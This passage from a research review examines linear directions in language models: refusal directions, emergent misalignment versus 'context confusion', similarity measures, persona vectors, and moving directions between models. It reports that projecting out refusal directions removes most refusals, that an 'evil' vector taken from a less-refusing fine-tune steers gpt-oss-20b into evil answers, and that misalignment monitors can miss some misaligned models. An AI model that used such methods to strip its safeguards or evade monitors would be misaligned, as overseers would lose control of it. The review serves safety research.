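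The directions did affect how the models refused. The direction from requests that treat the model as a person led models to stress that they are not human. The direction for incomplete requests produced short expressions of confusion.

Projecting the directions out revealed larger differences. The table gives the percentage of refused requests that the models no longer refused afterwards.

| Direction projected out | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
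|---|---|---|---|
| Least effective of the 11 | 0.9% | 14.1% | 0.0% |
| Most effective of the 11 | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| One direction from all 11 kinds of prompt | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

In Gemma, none of the 11 directions came close to removing refusal, but a single direction built from a mixture of all the prompts removed most of it. Those 11 directions seem to have failed mainly because each came from too narrow a set of examples. The results also depend on the test prompts. In another test, projecting out the safety direction suppressed most safety refusals but left refusal rates of roughly 30 to 50 per cent for other kinds of request.

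### How different directions can have the same effect

Two directions can differ and still share a component that controls the behaviour. Write the direction for refusals of kind k as

rₖ = au + btₖ, with a² + b² = 1

where u is a unit vector common to all kinds of refusal and tₖ is specific to one. If the specific parts are at right angles to u and to one another, the cosine similarity between any two of the directions is a². A similarity of 0.5 then means that a is 0.71. Adding 10 units of any of these directions moves the activation 7.1 units along u, so the effect on whether the model refuses is the same. The specific part can still change the wording.

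Joad and colleagues found some support for this account when they used sparse autoencoders to split the activations into features. A small core of features was active across the different kinds of refusal, and many others appeared in only one or a few. The account doesn't cover the nearly perpendicular pairs, for which *a* would be close to zero. Those directions could still have similar effects if later layers combine them, as in the model that adds up its two entries.

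Directions with similar steering effects, such as the dissimilar vectors produced by different extraction methods, can give different readings. Suppose training changes only how a model declines incomplete requests, and moves its activations by 4 units along the part specific to that kind of refusal. If b is 0.71, the projection on the direction for incomplete requests rises by about 2.8, while the projections on the other ten directions stay the same. A researcher who used the direction for incomplete requests to measure refusal in general would wrongly conclude that the model had become more inclined to refuse.

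### The dispute over emergent misalignment

Researchers disagree about whether emergently misaligned models trained on different data acquire the same direction. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026) report in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets converge on one linear representation of general misalignment, which researchers can use to control the behaviour.

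They also found a separate direction for a narrow solution, in which the model learns the harmful task without becoming broadly misaligned. Models learned this solution when the training objective included a KL divergence penalty. The general solution achieved a lower training loss and was more robust to perturbations, which may be why ordinary fine-tuning tends to produce it.

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, seem to find the opposite. They fine-tuned models on answers that were acceptable in one context but would be harmful in another. In one dataset, the answers recommended keeping and sharing research data, and the test questions were about what to do with app users' personal data. The second dataset was about choosing animals by sex, and its test was about gender equality among people. The third contained factual descriptions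 of dangerous acts, and its test was about physical safety.

The acceptable behaviour carried over to questions where it was harmful. Across two Llama and two Qwen3 models, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0.2–2.4 per cent to 11.9–31.2 per cent on the privacy questions, and from at most 3.4 per cent to at least 29.2 per cent on the gender equality questions. But on the eight questions usually used to test for emergent misalignment, the rate never exceeded 2 per cent. Bakman and colleagues call this narrow effect context confusion.

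For each subject, Bakman and colleagues computed a direction as the difference in mean activations between the fine-tuned model's misaligned and aligned answers. Adding this direction to the original model produced more misaligned answers than adding a random vector. The directions for the three subjects were nearly perpendicular, whereas Soligo and colleagues' 2025 paper on emergent misalignment reported cosine similarities above 0.8. Bakman and colleagues conclude from this contrast that their models had not learned a single "evilness" vector.

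The extraction method probably doesn't explain the difference, because Bakman and colleagues followed the 2025 paper. But they averaged the similarities over all layers, which could hide a few layers where the directions agree. The choice of models might explain some of the difference, since the 0.8 figure comes from the earlier paper's models. A fairer comparison would also train Bakman and colleagues' four models on harmful advice.

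The training data are the most likely explanation. Harmful medical advice and risky financial advice are both bad answers to the question asked, so a model can fit either dataset by becoming generally careless or malicious. Becoming careless or malicious would not help a model fit advice to keep research data. The misaligned answers that result from training on this advice also have little in common, since one recommends keeping personal data and another recommends choosing employees by sex.

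The two findings are therefore compatible. Training on harmful advice can use a general misalignment direction that training on acceptable advice does not use. Soligo and colleagues' narrow solution already shows that not all harmful training has to use the general direction. The context-confusion results rule out the possibility that one direction covers every kind of misalignment that training can cause. A monitor based on the general direction might miss the models in those experiments entirely, and projecting their activations onto that direction would be an easy way to check.

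*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) raises a separate doubt about whether emergent misalignment is stable enough to have one internal signature. In its experiments, differences in response length largely explained why a few aligned examples seemed to erase the misalignment almost immediately. With length controlled, models cycled repeatedly between misalignment and realignment. The paper finds only limited evidence for stable internal signatures. Length could also make models appear to converge more than they do if the harmful answers in several datasets are all shorter than the harmless ones.

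### Testing for a shared circuit

Models that share a direction could still produce it with different components. Haseeb and Tahir tested this in their three models trained on harmful medical, financial and sports advice. They looked at attention heads, the units within an attention module that each add a vector to the residual stream.

For each fine-tuned model, they copied the output of one attention head at a time into the original model and measured how far this turned the layer 23 activation towards the misalignment direction. They tested 368 heads and kept the five with the largest effect for each model. Three heads were in the top five for all three models, which would almost never happen by chance.

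They then did the reverse, replacing the outputs of the five selected heads with the original model's outputs while each fine-tuned model generated answers. The table gives the percentage of answers that were both misaligned and coherent.

| Model | No replacement | Five selected heads replaced | Five random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Finance | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
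| Sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The random heads came from the same layers as the selected ones, and their figures are averages over ten sets. The selected heads clearly contribute to the behaviour, although more than half of the medical model's misalignment remained without their fine-tuned outputs. The answers did not become less coherent.

One head can write many different vectors, so models can share heads without sharing a direction. To test this, Haseeb and Tahir also transplanted the outputs of the three shared heads from one fine-tuned model into another and measured how strongly each model preferred a fixed misaligned answer to an aligned one. The transplanted outputs had 59 to 119 per cent of the effect of the receiving model's own heads, so they were at least partly interchangeable.

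These results support convergence among models trained on harmful advice, but on a small scale. The replacement and transplant results come from nine prompts, and all three models started from the same weights. The rankings also used directions that Haseeb and Tahir extracted from the same 50 pairs of answers, which makes some agreement likely. Training each model again with new random seeds and extracting its direction from its own answers would show how much of the overlap remains. Repeating the test on context-confusion models would show whether the same heads contribute to misalignment that is not broad.

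### Why ordinary cosine similarity can mislead

Much of this evidence depends on cosine similarity, which treats every entry of an activation as equally important. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, points out that the result depends on the coordinates. If a layer computes Wh from the activation h, one can replace h with Dh and W with WD⁻¹ for any invertible matrix D, and the output stays the same:

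(WD⁻¹)(Dh) = Wh

For example, doubling the first entry of every activation and halving the weights that multiply it does not change the output. But it turns the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0, into (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.6. When Cain applied such a transformation to a small network that recognises digits, the predictions were identical, but the cosine similarity between two activations changed by 0.13 on average.

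The argument only partly applies to language models. Many transformers rescale each activation by its overall size before using it, so most changes of coordinates would alter the output. Fine-tuned copies of one model also start with the same coordinates. Comparing their directions is therefore not arbitrary, but cosine similarity alone doesn't show whether two directions give similar readings on real text.

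A covariance-weighted cosine measures this more directly. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, define it for two directions a and b as

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) √(bᵀΣb))

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations in the test data. It is equal to the ordinary correlation between the two sets of projections. If the entries of the activations are uncorrelated, the formula simply weights each entry by its variance.

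Suppose four test activations have a first entry of 10 or −10 and a second entry of 1 or −1. The entries have variances of 100 and 1 and are uncorrelated. The table gives the activations' projections on two pairs of directions.

| Activation | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, −0.8) | (0.1, 0.995) | (−0.1, 0.995) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 1) | 6.8 | 5.2 | 2.0 | 0.0 |
| (10, −1) | 5.2 | 6.8 | 0.0 | −2.0 |
| (−10, 1) | −5.2 | −6.8 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
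| (−10, −1) | −6.8 | −5.2 | −2.0 | 0.0 |

The directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.36 − 0.64 = −0.28, so they seem slightly opposed. Their weighted cosine is

(100 × 0.36 − 0.64) / (100 × 0.36 + 0.64) = 35.36 / 36.64 = 0.97

because both readings depend almost entirely on the first entry. The directions (0.1, 0.995) and (−0.1, 0.995) have an ordinary cosine similarity of 0.98 but a weighted cosine of about 0. They look almost identical, yet one gives no information about the other's reading.

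Ying and colleagues used the measure to compare probes for truthfulness in Llama-3.3-70B. They trained probes on five types of truth, from definitions to ethics, and on several kinds of lying, then tested each probe on the other datasets. The weighted cosine between two probes predicted how well one would do on the other's data with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs and could not distinguish a definitions probe that had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts from a sycophantic-lying probe that had 0.60 on definitions.

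The figure of 0.98 is less surprising than it looks, because each probe was nearly perfect on its own dataset. If another probe's readings on that dataset correlate with the first probe's, it will usually separate the same examples. Computing the weighted cosine also requires a probe trained on labelled examples from the new dataset, and anyone who has those examples can test transfer directly. So the measure is more useful for explaining transfer than for predicting it.

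The weighting also depends on what varies in the test data. If the first entry in the example represented answer length, the first two directions would have a weighted cosine of 0.97 because both measure length.

The correction may matter less for the refusal and context-confusion directions than for Ying and colleagues' probes. A probe can put a lot of weight on entries that hardly vary, and those entries make the ordinary cosine misleading. The refusal and context-confusion directions are differences in means, which are less prone to this because they aren't divided by the variance. Recomputing the published similarities with the weighted measure would be an easy way to check.

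Poor transfer does not rule out a common direction either. Probes that Ying and colleagues trained on the five types of truth did little better than chance on sycophantic lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55, but a single probe trained on all the datasets did well on every one. When the researchers removed the general directions and trained new probes, they also found directions that worked in one domain and were close to chance in the others. Both general and specific directions evidently exist, and which one a researcher finds depends on the examples.

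### A trained behaviour occupies a region

Researchers need to know how much two versions of the same behaviour differ before they conclude that two directions represent different behaviours. *On Potentiality and Actuality of Foundation Models* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) measured this difference for nine behaviours in 18 models. The behaviours included answering in a particular language, returning the last word of the input and applying a simple cipher, but none was a form of misalignment.

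Gröger and colleagues first trained LoRA adapters and split each adapter's effect into its average over all inputs and a remainder that varied with the input. The average alone preserved 86 per cent of the gain in the target behaviour. This gives some support to summarising fine-tuning as an average shift, but they kept a separate vector for every adapted weight matrix rather than one direction at one layer.

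Next, they trained the behaviours directly as constant shifts, with one vector per layer that the model adds to every activation. They changed the length and angle of each trained shift to see how much of the behaviour remained.

| Change to the trained shift | Keeps at least 90% of the gain | Keeps at least half of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply its length | by 0.80 to 1.34 | by 0.61 to 1.86 |
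| Rotate it | by up to 34° | by up to 50° |
| Rotate it towards another trait's shift | by up to 13° | by up to 26° |

The last row covers only the four behaviours that call for the same trait on every input, such as a language or persona.

A vector rotated by 34° keeps 83 per cent of its length along the original direction, and one rotated by 50° keeps 64 per cent. Shortening the shift without rotating it causes the same losses at similar lengths, 80 and 61 per cent of the original. The simplest explanation is that only the component along the original direction matters and the rest does very little, so a tolerance of 34° need not mean that many different directions produce the behaviour. Rotating towards another trait does more damage because the added component has an effect of its own.

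Independently trained versions of a behaviour also lie in the same region. Gröger and colleagues trained each behaviour with three random seeds and tested five points along each straight line between the results. At the worst point on each line, the model typically kept 99 per cent of the gain.

The versions can still point in noticeably different directions. The constant shift for a behaviour had an average cosine similarity of only 0.53 with the average effect of a LoRA adapter trained for the same behaviour, which is in the same range as the similarities between different kinds of refusal. The two studies measured different kinds of vector, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a similarity of 0.5 is weak evidence that two directions represent different behaviours.

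Within each model, the behaviours that the trained shift produced most reliably tended to have the largest regions, with a Spearman correlation of 0.64. Position within a region is less informative. Two shifts can differ in length by a factor of 1.7 and both keep at least 90 per cent of the gain, so a much larger projection does not necessarily mean a stronger disposition. Conversely, the two LLaMA runs that ended at the same position on the main axis had very different rates of misaligned answers.

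### Does adding directions improve prediction?

To check whether one direction is enough, researchers can test whether adding more directions helps predict the behaviour of models trained on new data. For example, they might measure two directions in four fine-tuned models, then try to predict the rate of harmful answers in a fifth.

| Fine-tuning dataset | Position on the two directions | Harmful answers |
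|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 10% |
| B | (2, 0) | 20% |
| C | (0, 1) | 10% |
| D | (1, 1) | 20% |
| New | (1, 2) | 30% |

A linear regression on the first direction alone, fitted to datasets A to D, predicts 15 per cent for the new model. A regression on both directions correctly predicts 30 per cent. This seems to show that one direction is not enough, but the prediction from both can be rewritten as

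β₀ + β₁(h · v₁) + β₂(h · v₂) = β₀ + h · (β₁v₁ + β₂v₂)

which uses a single direction, β₁v₁ + β₂v₂. In the example, this direction lies halfway between the original two. One direction was enough after all, and the researchers had simply chosen the wrong one. The same is true of any linear prediction of a single rate, however many directions it uses.

Researchers have to allow a non-linear prediction to show that a behaviour needs more than one direction. Suppose that one harmful dataset moves a model to (3, 0), another moves it to (0, 3), and a harmless one moves it to (1.5, 1.5). The harmless model's projection onto any direction is halfway between those of the harmful models, so no threshold on a single projection can put both harmful models on one side and the harmless model on the other. A rule that flags a model if either coordinate exceeds 2 classifies all three correctly. One would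 expect to need such a rule for models with nearly perpendicular directions, such as those with context confusion.

The test should compare three predictors on the same unseen datasets: the canonical direction, the best single direction fitted to all the training datasets together, and a non-linear combination of several directions. If the fitted direction predicts better than the canonical one, the canonical direction was a poor choice. If the combination predicts better than the fitted direction, one direction is probably not enough. Researchers should apply the same non-linear method to the single directions, because otherwise an improvement could come from the method alone. They should also try as many random directions as the combination uses.

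Nghiem and colleagues' seven-trait monitor comes closest to such a test. Its honesty direction alone did nearly as well as all seven together, so most of the improvement over the main axis came from using a better direction rather than more directions.

The researchers have to hold out whole datasets and extract every direction without them. If a second direction reduces the error on 100 checkpoints that all come from privacy training, that counts as only one successful prediction and gives little reason to expect a lower error on medical advice.

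## Reusing a direction in another model or at another stage of training

Extracting a direction takes labelled examples from the model, which some models refuse to produce, so researchers would like to extract a direction once and reuse it elsewhere. Reuse is simplest between fine-tuned copies of one model, because they start with the same coordinates. Separately trained models have unrelated coordinates, so researchers first have to translate the direction from one model's coordinates to the other's.

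### Why coordinates differ between models

Training starts from random weights, so there is no reason to expect the first entry of one model's activations to represent the same thing as the first entry of another's. The number of entries can also differ. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096, Qwen2.5 7B has 3,584 and Phi-4 has 5,120. Mistral 7B has 4,096 like Llama, but that doesn't make their entries correspond. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) describes this lack of a known correspondence as the main obstacle to comparing models directly.

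*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) proposes a way to compare activations between models. Researchers run a fixed set of examples, called anchors, through both models and describe every other activation by its cosine similarity to the anchors' activations in the same model. Rotating, reflecting or rescaling all of a model's activations leaves these similarities unchanged.

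For example, suppose model B is the same as model A except that its activations are rotated by 90°. In model A, a harmfulness direction is (0.6, 0.8).

| Anchor | Activation in A | Activation in B | Cosine similarity with the direction in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0.6 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 0.8 |
| 3 | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | −0.6 |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (1, 0) | −0.8 |

The correct direction in B is (−0.8, 0.6). Copying (0.6, 0.8) into B would give a direction at right angles to it, so the projection would not measure harmfulness. To translate the direction, one multiplies each anchor's activation in B by the number in the last column and adds the results. This gives (−1.6, 1.2), and scaling it to length 1 gives the correct direction.

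Researchers can also use the anchors to fit a map from one model's activations to the other's. *PRISM* (2026) fits a linear map between a smaller and a larger model of the same family, using only benign inputs. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) uses orthogonal Procrustes, which finds the rotation that best matches paired vectors. Real models differ by more than a rotation, so all these translations are approximate.

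### The anchor-projection method

In *Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations*, Kim and Han (2026) applied the five-step anchor method to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B, Phi-4 and Gemma 2 9B.

1. Run 300 anchor prompts through each model m and record the activation at the last token. Subtract the model's average over the anchors and scale each result to length 1. These vectors are the rows of a matrix Aₘ.
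2. In each source model, compute the difference in means for a property and scale it to length 1, which gives vₘ.
3. Convert it to anchor coordinates, uₘ = Aₘvₘ. This is a list of 300 cosine similarities, whatever the size of the model.
4. Average the lists from the source models to get c, which Kim and Han call the canonical direction.
5. Translate it into a new model with v(new) = A(new)ᵀc, where ᵀ swaps the matrix's rows and columns.

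The last step only approximately inverts the third. It builds the new direction from anchor activations alone, so it loses any component outside their span. The new direction is also biased towards the directions in which the anchors vary most. If anchors 1 and 3 in the example each appeared three times, the translated direction would have a cosine similarity of only 0.87 with the correct one.

Kim and Han tested ten properties, including refusal, sycophancy, toxicity and mathematics. Directions for the same property in Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi had an average cosine similarity of 0.79 in anchor coordinates. On average, the directions for mathematics were the most similar (0.91 to 0.97), closely followed by those for refusal (0.87 to 0.94), and those for scientific reasoning were the least similar (0.41 to 0.72). Gemma's directions had an average similarity of only 0.19 with those of the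 other four models.

### Detection in unseen models

For detection, Kim and Han trained probes on the anchor coordinates of prompts from four models and tested them on the fifth, leaving out each model in turn. One probe identified which of the ten properties a prompt had, and ten others each separated positive from negative examples of one property. The last two rows of the table give the refusal probe's results on new datasets.

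| Test | Average of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying one of ten properties, accuracy | 83% | 16% |
| Positive against negative examples, mean AUROC | 0.95 | 0.74 |
| Refusal on JailbreakBench, AUROC | 0.81 | 0.68 |
| Refusal on XSTest, AUROC | 0.96 | 0.78 |

The method needs few anchors and few source models. With Mistral as the unseen model, 75 anchors gave a mean AUROC of 0.952, compared with 0.956 for 300. Using Llama as the only source model gave 0.938.

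These results are better evidence for the common coordinates than for a canonical direction, because the probes learned their own weights for the 300 coordinates and did not use c. The probes may also have learned to recognise datasets, since the toxic examples were internet comments and the non-toxic ones were news articles. In the ten-way test, gender bias and race bias were the only two properties whose examples came from the same benchmark, and the probe often confused them. In Mistral, it correctly labelled all of the gender-bias prompts but only 1 per cent of the race-bias prompts.

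The probes also measure a property of the prompt rather than a disposition of the model. The refusal examples, for instance, were harmful and harmless requests, and the activation came from the last token before the answer. A model might distinguish the two kinds of request perfectly and still comply with the harmful ones.

### Steering an unseen model

The steering experiments did use the canonical direction. Kim and Han built it from the other four models, translated it into Mistral and added it to the residual stream at strengths from −5 to 5. The table gives the percentage of answers that LlamaGuard 3, a safety classifier, labeled safe, first at −5 and then at 5.

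| Test set | No steering | Translated direction | Mistral's own direction | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | 81 | 64 to 86 | 58 to 89 | 79 to 82 |
| JailbreakBench | 33 | 22 to 65 | 10 to 54 | 40 to 47 |
| XSTest | 86 | 54 to 100 | 39 to 94 | 86 to 88 |

The translated direction had 71 to 98 per cent of the effect of Mistral's own direction, even though it was built without any labelled examples from Mistral. For sentiment and emotion, it had a little under half the effect.

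Kim and Han call these percentages refusal rates, but LlamaGuard also counts a harmless answer or garbled text as safe. Garbling is plausible at this strength, since even a random direction reduced Mistral's accuracy on school mathematics from 64 to 14 per cent. But garbling can't explain why safe answers became rarer at −5, so the direction does seem to affect the response to harmful requests. The comparison used only one random direction.

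Kim and Han also used labelled examples to compute directions in each model, and chose its layer by how well those directions agreed with the other models' directions. The claim that the new model needs no labelled examples is therefore slightly too strong. Choosing layers this way probably mattered little for detection, because using the layer five eighths of the way through every model worked about as well.

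### A transfer that failed

In *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently*, Gjølbye, Hansen and Koyejo (2026) tried to move directions from R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a Qwen-based model trained to reason at length, to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. These two models should have been easier to match because both have 28 layers and 3,584 entries per activation.

Three language models labelled each sentence of the source model's reasoning with one of six behaviours. For each behaviour, ridge regression gave a direction at layer 13, after adjusting for the length of the reasoning. This direction was translated to the receiving model by matching tokens between the two models to their nearest neighbours on a separate set of texts. The translated direction was then compared with how often the receiving model showed the behaviour on programming problems.

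| Behaviour | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Strategy shifting | 0.031 |
| Uncertainty monitoring | −0.002 |
| Self-correction | 0.004 |
| Verification | −0.019 |
| Problem restatement | −0.053 |
| Subgoal decomposition | 0.160 |

The direction for subgoal decomposition also correlated with problem difficulty (0.132), so it may partly have tracked difficulty. Steering the receiver along the four main directions at nine strengths produced no steady change in the behaviours, accuracy or reasoning length.

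These results most likely differ from Kim and Han's because the two studies measured different things. Harmfulness is a property of a request the model has just read, and most language models need to represent it. How often a model changes strategy depends on what it does over thousands of tokens of its own reasoning. Reasoning training may have given the source model representations that an ordinary instruction-tuned model lacks. Gjølbye and colleagues' test was also harder, because they predicted differences in frequency within one set of problems, while many of Kim and Han's probes separated prompts from different datasets.

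The translation could also be the problem. Nearest-neighbour matching relies on individual pairs of tokens, so a few poor matches could rotate the direction a lot. Kim and Han instead described every direction by its similarity to the same 300 prompts. They also averaged over several source models, but this probably made little difference, because their probes worked nearly as well with Llama as the only source.

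Gjølbye and colleagues do not report how well directions extracted from the receiver itself would have predicted these behaviours. If the correlation for those directions were also near zero, the problem would lie in the directions, not the transfer. They conclude that behaviour directions do not transfer as functional controls even between models of comparable scale. That is too general, because they tested only one pair of models and one method of translation. Applying anchor projection to the same six directions would show how much of the failure came from the translation.

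### Persona vectors during pretraining

Checkpoints of one model start training with the same coordinates, but these can change as training continues. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) followed vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour through 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B.

A model in early pretraining can't follow a system prompt, so the researchers adapted the extraction method. They gave the model a description of a character called Alex, either malicious or kind, and a sentence to continue, such as one in which Alex finds a neighbour's wallet. They filtered the continuations with a judge and took the difference in means, as in the usual method.

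The first usable vectors appeared after about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, or roughly 13 billion tokens. The real vectors had effects three to ten times as large as those of random vectors and vectors from shuffled labels, which had effects close to zero. The vector for evil had nearly its full effect at about 0.22 per cent of pretraining, but the one for humour hardly worked even at the end. The representations may exist even earlier, since the method only works once the model can write coherent text.

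Vectors from early in pretraining still steered the finished model after supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with vectors from the end of pretraining. Vectors from later checkpoints worked better.

A similarity of 0.3 between the early and final vectors is a much bigger problem for measurement than for steering. Only 9 per cent of the early vector's squared length lies along the final vector. If the final vector is the right one, variation along the rest of the early vector could easily dominate a reading. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested whether early vectors steer the finished model, not whether projections onto them predict how it behaves.

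The effect of a persistent direction also changed during training. In OLMo-3, preference training reduced the effect of steering towards evil and sycophancy, while supervised fine-tuning had already reduced it for impoliteness. In Apertus 8B, vectors for evil taken before 13 trillion tokens of training had almost no effect on the finished model. Moskvoretskii and colleagues expressed steering strength as a fraction of the average activation length, but still had to retune it after post-training. For Apertus, they raised it from 0.2 to 0.5 for sycophancy and from 0.15 to 0.7 for impoliteness.

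### Recovering a direction from a fine-tuned relative

Transfer is most useful when a model will not produce the examples needed to extract a direction. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) encountered this problem in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, an audit of 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. gpt-oss-20b refused to write positive examples whenever the system prompt mentioned "evil", so they could not compute the difference between positive and negative examples.

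They used a public fine-tuned version of gpt-oss-20b that refuses much less. Its answers averaged 55.6 out of 100 for evil under the positive prompts and 3.8 under the negative ones. They extracted the vector from these answers and added it to the original model without translating between coordinates. The original model's answers reached an average evil score of 61.6 when the vector was added at layer 14 at the highest strength tested.

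The standard deviation was 44.4, close to the maximum of 48.6 possible for scores between 0 and 100 with this average, so most answers must have scored near 0 or near 100. Zeng and colleagues found that in the remaining refusals, the model's written reasoning included a statement that it was heading towards harmful content, and then moved away from that content.

This shows that the original model responds to the vector, but not that the vector measures a disposition the model already had. Adding a strong enough vector could produce evil answers even in a model with no such tendency. The audit did not test random or shuffled vectors for comparison, and gpt-oss-20b itself scored the answers. The reported peak is the best result from several layers and strengths. Zeng and colleagues therefore do not claim to have found a unique direction for harmfulness.

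### Checks after each move

Researchers can first check the direction's sign by running a few dozen labelled examples through the receiving model and confirming that those with the trait have higher projections. In Kim and Han's anchor coordinates, Gemma's direction for factual questions had a cosine similarity of −0.11 to −0.14 with those of the other models. A direction translated between Gemma and one of those models would give almost no information and would have the wrong sign.

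The scale needs new reference points in the receiving model. Suppose harmless examples average 2 and harmful ones average 6 in the source model, but the averages are 10 and 30 in the receiving model. A projection of 14 would exceed the harmless average by three times the gap between the two averages on the old scale, but by only a fifth of that gap on the new one. Alarm thresholds also need to be recalibrated, as they did when Nghiem and colleagues moved the seven-trait monitor from LoRA to full fine-tuning.

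The best layer can change as well. Kim and Han's rule selected a layer three eighths of the way through Llama but three quarters of the way through Qwen. Zeng and colleagues found that steering most often peaked at layer 20 in Qwen3-8B and at layer 15 in gpt-oss-20b. Researchers should choose the layer using separate data from the data they use to test the direction, as with the original extraction.

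Testing the correlation with behaviour takes the most work, because it requires several fine-tuned versions of the receiving model, including harmless ones, and a measured rate of the behaviour in each. Extracting a direction from the receiving model as well, where possible, helps explain a failure. If only the translated direction fails, the translation is probably at fault. If both fail, the trait may not have a useful direction in that model. Anyone with enough labelled examples for this comparison could use the receiving model's own direction, so transfer saves little work unless that model refuses to produce examples or the aim is to compare several models on one scale.

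Researchers need to repeat the specificity controls when they reuse a direction. Syed's misalignment directions failed these controls after he moved them between model families. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* adds a useful control, which fits the rotation between two models after shuffling the pairs so that each concept in one model is matched with a different concept in the other. If a direction translated with this rotation works as well as one translated with a rotation fitted to the correct pairs, the correspondence between the models contributed nothing.
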